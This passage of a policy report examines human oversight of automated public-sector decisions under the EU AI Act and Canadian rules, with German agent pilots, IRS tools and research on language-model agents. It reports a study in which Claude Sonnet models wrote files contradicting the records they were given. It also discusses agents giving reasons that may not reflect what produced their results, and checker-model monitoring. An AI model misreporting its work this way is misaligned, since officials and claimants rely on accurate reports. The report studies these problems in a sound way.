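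Robodebt's income averaging would almost certainly fall outside this definition. The software estimated what someone had earned each fortnight using a method that people had fully specified, so it did not infer how to produce its output. The duties in Articles 14 and 26 would therefore not have applied, regardless of how many false debts it raised.

The same test gives these probable results for other systems, if the Act had applied in every country:

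| System | Method | Subject | High-risk AI? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finnish tax decisions | Rules written by people | Tax | No |
| Robodebt | Averaging | Benefits | No |
| Michigan's MiDAS | Fixed rules and averaging | Benefits | Probably not |
| HMRC's travel matching | Data matching with a 12-week limit | Benefits | Probably not |
| Dutch childcare risk model | Scorecard learned from past applications | Benefits | Yes |
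| DWP's advances model | Machine learning | Benefits | Yes |
| Australia's aged-care tool | Fixed rules and regression equations | Care services | Disputed |

The last one is disputed because CMS's summary lists linear and logistic regression, two common statistical methods, among the excluded techniques. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* argues that the Act covers logistic regression when an authority uses it to assess eligibility for benefits. This seems the better reading, since the weights in such an equation are derived from data, not written by hand. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) says the guidelines' examples have no obvious underlying logic and worsen existing contradictions about rules written by people.

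One reason to treat learning systems more strictly is that people can read and correct a hand-written rule. But Robodebt and MiDAS did enormous damage with rules that anyone could have read. Finland is better placed than most countries because its 2023 law covers decisions made under hand-written rules, and the AI Act will cover learning models that help officials assess benefits. An EU country without a law like Finland's will have much weaker duties for software that follows hand-written rules.

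### Postponement to December 2027

Benefits agencies do not yet have to comply with Articles 14 and 26. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation adopted on 8 July, amended the Act to postpone them. The new date for benefits and similar uses is 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The duties for AI in certain regulated products follow on 2 August 2028, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

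The draft guidelines on high-risk systems are not binding. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) reports that the final version is due by the end of 2026, so how they treat tax and summarising tools could still change. Until December 2027, the GDPR and national law are the main protection for someone whose claim a machine-learning model has flagged.

### Canada's impact levels

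Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board Secretariat introduced in 2019, applies to federal agencies. An agency must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose weighted answers place the system at a level from I to IV. Software may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. The directive also covers rule-based software, so a federal agency could not avoid it by arguing that income averaging is not AI.

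The drawback is that the agency fills in the questionnaire about its own system. Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, examined the assessment for the software that sorts applications for Canadian visitor visas. The immigration department's answers placed it at level II, "moderate impact", which requires measures such as peer review, basic bias testing and a human override. The system works as follows:

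1. A decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of simple tests, puts applications into tiers by complexity.
2. It automatically finds some routine applicants eligible, but cannot refuse anyone.
3. An officer checks whether each of these applicants is admissible to Canada, and can reconsider their eligibility.
4. Officers decide the other applications and make every refusal.

Officers do not know the sorting rules or see the system's analysis. This protects their judgement from automation bias, much as the British benefits department does by hiding its risk scores. Officers can also explain a refusal, because they made the decision themselves, but they cannot explain why an application ended up in a slower tier.

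The department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain than the more complex models its peer reviewers had suggested testing. So far this has mainly helped developers and auditors, because neither officers nor applicants can see how the tree treated a particular case.

The EU's AI Act treats AI that helps examine visa applications as high-risk. Officers who never saw the output could hardly interpret it as Article 14 requires, so an EU agency that hid it from them would need someone else to oversee the system. Officers who saw the output could question it more easily, but it could also influence them. An agency could perhaps avoid this influence by having officers record their own view before they see the output.

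The assessment rated the effect on applicants' rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Das and colleagues contrast this with Reddit posts by people waiting for visas, including a pregnant woman who wanted her parents with her for the birth. Another user wrote that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to over 390.

These posts are weak evidence about the software because only about 5% of the 3,227 in the sample, roughly 160, dealt specifically with visitor visas, and they cannot show whether the sorting caused anyone's delay. The sorting may even have shortened waits by saving officers time. But the questionnaire makes delay easy to overlook. Only nine of its 65 questions on risk ask for a long answer, so an agency can complete most of it without discussing how a year's wait affects a family.

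### What Canada's register records

Canada published its first government-wide AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 organisations. About 86% of the systems were for government employees, and according to the entries, trained staff make the decisions. For example, the border agency's security screening software flags areas of concern, but officers make the final decision.

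The register therefore gives a simple answer about who is responsible, but little information about what that person can do. Entries rarely describe how staff learn to use a system or recognise its failures. The fields that Das and colleagues list include the organisation, developer and vendor, but none identifies an official who approved the system or can stop it. A Finnish deployment decision does show who approved the launch.

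One border system, Fuzzy Search, flags travellers and goods as high-risk and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags, so a reader cannot tell whether an officer may ignore a flag or must act on it.

The study examined the register, not the workplaces, so a missing description of training does not prove that staff received none. The impact assessments might fill some of the gaps, but few are public. Das and colleagues cite a separate count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools, or about 12, had published government assessments, though some of the others may not have needed one.

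The immigration department has used a tool called Chinook since 2018 to condense visa applications so that officers can decide them faster. Chinook does not appear in the register under that name. The department says it is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and does not make decisions. Immigration lawyers have complained that officers sometimes rely on the condensed information and send generic refusals. An officer who reads only what Chinook displays has full power to approve a visa but may never see the document that would justify approval. A register limited to "AI" can easily leave out a tool like this, just as the European definition leaves out income averaging.

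### Whether the rules produce capable overseers

Supporters can argue that these rules give badly equipped reviewers some legal backing. A counsellor with five minutes per interview could normally only ask a manager for more time. Under Article 26, the agency might be breaking the law if it fails to provide "the necessary support", and a regulator could ask it to show what training and authority its reviewers have. Agencies also have less to gain from adding a token human reviewer, since this does not change how the Act classifies the system.

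The main objection is that the rules require a capable overseer but do nothing to provide one. A critic quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea". Article 26 leaves agencies free to organise their own resources. An agency could give an official a one-day course, written permission to override the software and 2,000 flagged claims a week, which allows about 68 seconds per claim in a 37.5-hour week. The agency could argue that it had met each requirement, though experiments on automated advice give little reason to expect the official to catch most errors.

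On paper, the Act bars an agency from using a high-risk system if it cannot find competent people to oversee it. Had a similar duty applied to HMRC's travel matching in 2025, it would have been a reason to delay the rollout until experienced staff were available.

The effect of these rules will depend largely on whether regulators are willing to stop a system that saves money. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", so a regulator could reasonably ask for proof, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. But neither article expressly requires an agency to run that test, whereas Green wanted evidence that oversight works before a system goes into use. Canada's requirement for a human decision at the higher levels is similarly weak, because an official can meet it by accepting every recommendation.

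## Language-model agents in public offices

The European and Canadian rules on oversight mostly assume that an official looks at one output, such as a score or a recommended decision. A language-model agent produces its output through a series of steps, which it chooses itself to reach a goal set by a person. It carries out each step with a tool, such as a search of the case file, and uses the result to choose the next. An agent working on a housing benefit claim might sort the documents, find that a payslip is missing, write to the claimant and draft the decision.

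Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, distinguish agents from hand-written rules, learned models that experts can read, learned models that experts cannot read, and general-purpose models that only respond to requests. Robodebt's averaging belongs with the hand-written rules, and the Dutch childcare scorecard with the readable models. An agent usually contains a general-purpose model, so it is at least as hard to inspect, and it can also take actions. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that people therefore have to supervise it while it runs. Once an agent has sent a letter, an official can no longer discard it as they could a bad draft.

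### The four powers of control

An agent will give reasons for any result, in as much detail as an official wants, but those reasons may not be what produced the result. How much this matters depends on the decision. An agent might recommend refusing a claim because the applicant has €12,000 in savings. If the bank statement shows that sum and the legal limit is lower, the refusal is sound however the model reached it. Officials can rely much less on the explanation when the agent has judged whether a claimant's excuse is believable, because the model may have reacted to a foreign name and then given an acceptable reason. Human officials do this too, but an agency can test the agent by running the same case again with a different name, which it cannot do with a caseworker who has already read the file.

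The official can still override the final result, but that result depends on many earlier choices that nobody has reviewed. If an agent takes 20 steps and has an independent 98% chance of getting each one right, it gets them all right about 67% of the time (0.98^20). The real figure could be higher, since agents sometimes correct their own mistakes. Still, a reviewer who sees only the draft may never learn, for example, that the agent filed a bank statement under the wrong person in the third step.

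Changing the rule is harder because no official wrote it. Officials write the agent's instructions, but the model's training determines how it applies them. Someone who thinks the agent treats late payslips too harshly can add a sentence to the instructions, but then has to test many cases to find out whether it worked and what else it changed. Finland's 2023 law keeps such systems out of fully automated decisions for this reason. An agency can recover some control by combining the model with ordinary code. For example, the model can find the savings figure, and a fixed rule can compare it with the legal limit.

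An agency can usually stop an agent by cutting off its access to the files. However, the supplier may be able to change or withdraw the model without asking any official. If the model changes, the agency's earlier tests no longer describe the system it is using. Running a model on the agency's own computers avoids these problems but needs expensive hardware.

### Care applications in German municipalities

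*Deutschland kann KI*, a report by Germany's digital ministry (BMDS), describes 20 pilots run in 19 municipalities between March and May 2026. The ministry calls the programme "agentic", though some products only wrote meeting minutes. No software decided a case by itself, and a caseworker had to check the work and approve the result.

The district of Borken tested software on applications for help with the cost of care. It split each file into separate documents, named and classified them, and then extracted financial data to check the applicant's assets. The first stage was 76.7% accurate and the asset check 60%, against a target of over 90%. A 75-page application required about 1.3 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and cost about one US dollar. Total processing time fell by 20%.

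At 60% accuracy, staff cannot safely rely on the asset check without repeating much of it. If the software counts an account twice, a care-home resident could lose help they are entitled to. The pilot's results include the time saved but not the share of errors that staff caught. The time saved is a benefit only if staff caught nearly all the errors. The ministry recommends training staff to resist automation bias.

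Another product, myo formfix, guided people through care applications in Cologne, Heinsberg and two Berlin districts. The ministry reports that staff time per application fell from 260 to 180 minutes, and the total wait from 85 to 47 days. It gives identical savings for every location, so the figures are probably pooled. In Nettetal, 18 people submitted complete housing benefit applications through a new online service, which still required a second person to check the work. That is too few to tell how well the check would work under a normal caseload.

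In *Agentische KI und vollständige Verwaltungsentscheidungsprozesse in der Bundesverwaltung* (Jünger and Rupp, 2026), members of the opposition party AfD asked how the German federal government would prevent human reviewers from simply confirming what the AI had in effect already decided. The government had said earlier that its current projects supported staff and kept a human in the loop. It had also said that whether AI could one day carry out a whole decision procedure would depend on factors such as the legal basis, the effect on fundamental rights and the oversight required by the EU's AI Act.

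### Summaries and answers to the public

The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has used agents to prepare work for its staff. Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025) reported that three offices, including the one that handles appeals, would use a Salesforce product to search and summarise cases. The agency's workforce had fallen that year from 100,000 to about 75,000. An appeal is supposed to catch earlier mistakes. An appeals officer still decides, but if a summary omits the crucial document, the taxpayer could lose that second chance.

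Outsiders can learn only part of what the IRS does with AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US government's audit office, counted 126 active uses at the agency in June 2025. Of these, 65 were either too sensitive to report publicly or exempt as research and development.

Far more contacts involve answering questions. The Washington Times (2026) reports 25 million sessions with the tax agency's chatbots and voicebots in one filing season. These bots are not necessarily agents, and they do not decide what anyone owes. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*, the agency's inspector general found 29 inadequate responses, and 44 keywords or questions that the debt collection chatbot handled badly. These counts do not show how often taxpayers got bad answers, because one faulty response could reach a single taxpayer or thousands.

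Wrong advice can harm people without producing a decision they can appeal. Rystrøm and colleagues cite a New York City chatbot that wrongly told business owners they could take a cut of their workers' tips. If a chatbot leads someone to leave a deduction off a tax return, the tax office may assess the return correctly as filed, and no official has made a mistake in the case.

An older British tool shows that staff correct software when they can see the right answer. DWP used it to match the medical conditions that claimants typed into a form with an official list. According to slides published by UKAuthority, it had processed 735,000 cases since July 2020 with 35% accuracy, and staff corrected the other 65%, about 478,000 cases. DWP planned to improve it with a language model. The department told The Independent that a caseworker makes the decision, as it did about its fraud model. If the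 new model is right 95% of the time, staff will have much less to correct, but they may also check less carefully.

Some officials doubt that agencies can afford to keep people checking AI agents' work. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT and security manager at the US Department of Agriculture: "we just don't have the resources anymore." Rojas would give agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping people involved and said that someone who gives a gun to a child is "still responsible for the consequences". Rojas was talking about networks and IT tools, where monitoring can detect a breach, but that kind of monitoring does not detect a wrongly refused benefit claim.

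### Three studies of agents in public work

Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six officials from six German agencies about how their organisations supervise digital projects. Separate units, such as those for data protection and cybersecurity, could veto a project. But they stepped in only at particular moments, such as when a project began or used a new kind of data, and generally stopped supervising it once they had approved it. Some project teams scaled back their plans before showing them to these units. Only one official knew of a body with formal authority over AI in their organisation.

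The researchers conclude that agents need continuous oversight, much of it by the departments that use them, with some central coordination. This would add work for staff who already found supervising imperfect software a burden. The sample was only six people, all of whom had taken a course on AI that one of the researchers coordinated. They also described existing digital projects, so the conclusion about agents is partly an inference. The inference is reasonable, because a supplier could change the model a week after the data protection unit approved it.

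Approval also requires evidence that the agent works, and published tests provide little of it. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,304 papers on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare systems. They found no test that met all their criteria, which were to cover a whole process, use realistic public-sector tasks, and report both cost and fairness. Cost appeared in 20.7% of the papers and fairness in 1.9%, and only one paper reported both. An agency choosing an agent on its benchmark scores would therefore rarely learn whether the agent treats foreign applicants worse, which was the main fault in the Dutch childcare model.

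The researchers labelled 54 papers by hand to check the language model's classification. They argue that the model was generally more generous than they were, so it is unlikely to have missed a suitable test. It was more generous on realism and on covering a whole process, but stricter on relevance to the public sector, accepting 15.2% of papers where the researchers accepted 23.5%, so it may have overlooked some. The overall finding probably still holds, because a suitable test also had to report both cost and fairness.

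In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) tested what agents do with vague instructions. They built four sets of records for realistic public-service jobs: allocating a city budget, planning hospital staffing, assembling a course catalogue and monitoring waterways. Each set contained problems to find, such as pending reviews and gaps in the data. Ten models worked through every job 15 times under each of four instructions, for a total of 2,400 runs of up to 50 steps. Three instructions were open-ended, such as "Do what you want," and the fourth asked for a short summary of the files. Another 600 runs told the models to look at the files and see what needed doing.

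| Instruction | Runs that read the records | Runs that produced a file or a self-chosen task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-ended | 97% | 19% |
| See what needs doing (nine models) | 90% | 19% |
| Summarise the files | 50% | 86% |

At least 36% of the summary runs must have produced something without reading the records. The wording of the request may partly explain this, because a model could satisfy it by listing the file names.

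Nearly all the files that contradicted the records in open-ended runs came from one model, Claude Sonnet 4. It wrote files that agreed with the records in 37.2% of its runs and files that contradicted them in 13.3%, so about a quarter of its checkable results contained something false. The researchers' provider then stopped offering that model, so they used its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the additional runs. In those runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on the planted problems more often than any other model, in 87% of its runs, and was the only one whose files contradicted the records, in 35%. The instruction had also changed, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the new model. An agency whose supplier replaced a model would have the same difficulty unless it repeated its old tests.

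The ten models were well behind the best available by late 2026. They also could not ask questions, although in 32.4% of open-ended runs they wrote that they needed an instruction. Newer models in a real office would probably fail to act much less often. The false statements are the more useful warning, because a busy official can easily notice a missing report but not a wrong budget figure in a completed report. The researchers' university used the test to choose a model for advising applicants and picked Mistral Small, which wrote very little but never contradicted the records.

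### Complete logs and checks on every decision

Agents could also make decisions easier to account for. Caseworkers seldom record every document they open, but software can do so automatically. To answer Jünger and Rupp's questions, an agency would have to keep the inputs, intermediate steps, tools used, data retrieved, model version and outputs. With such a record, Kela might have quickly found out why its software had miscalculated R.L.'s study time.

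Nobody could read all these logs, though. At three-quarters of a word per token, the 1.3 million tokens for one Borken application come to almost a million words, or about 65 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Much of that is probably the same pages processed repeatedly. A reviewer would need a short record that links each fact in the draft to the page it came from, with the full log available if someone disputes the result. Even the full log might not show why the agent did what it did.

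A second model could check every decision and send doubtful ones to staff. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, of which 2,000 are wrong. The checker catches 80% of the wrong ones and mistakenly flags 5% of the others:

- Staff receive 1,600 real errors and 4,900 false alarms.
- At ten minutes each, these 6,500 cases take about 1,080 hours, compared with about 16,700 hours to review everything.
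- The checker misses 400 wrong decisions.

This would be much better than checking 50 random cases a month. But the agency would have to measure the 80% itself, by planting errors and sampling the cases that the checker passed. If both models come from the same supplier, they may misread the same documents, and the checker would then catch far fewer errors. Reviewers may also start dismissing warnings too quickly once they find that three-quarters are false.

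Somebody would have to decide which standard the checker applies to each decision. A checker that used the department's own instructions would have approved every correctly averaged Robodebt debt, while one that used the legislation might have flagged the first. But officials in the department already had legal advice that averaging was doubtful, so a flag would have helped only if a particular person had to respond to it and could stop the debts in the meantime.
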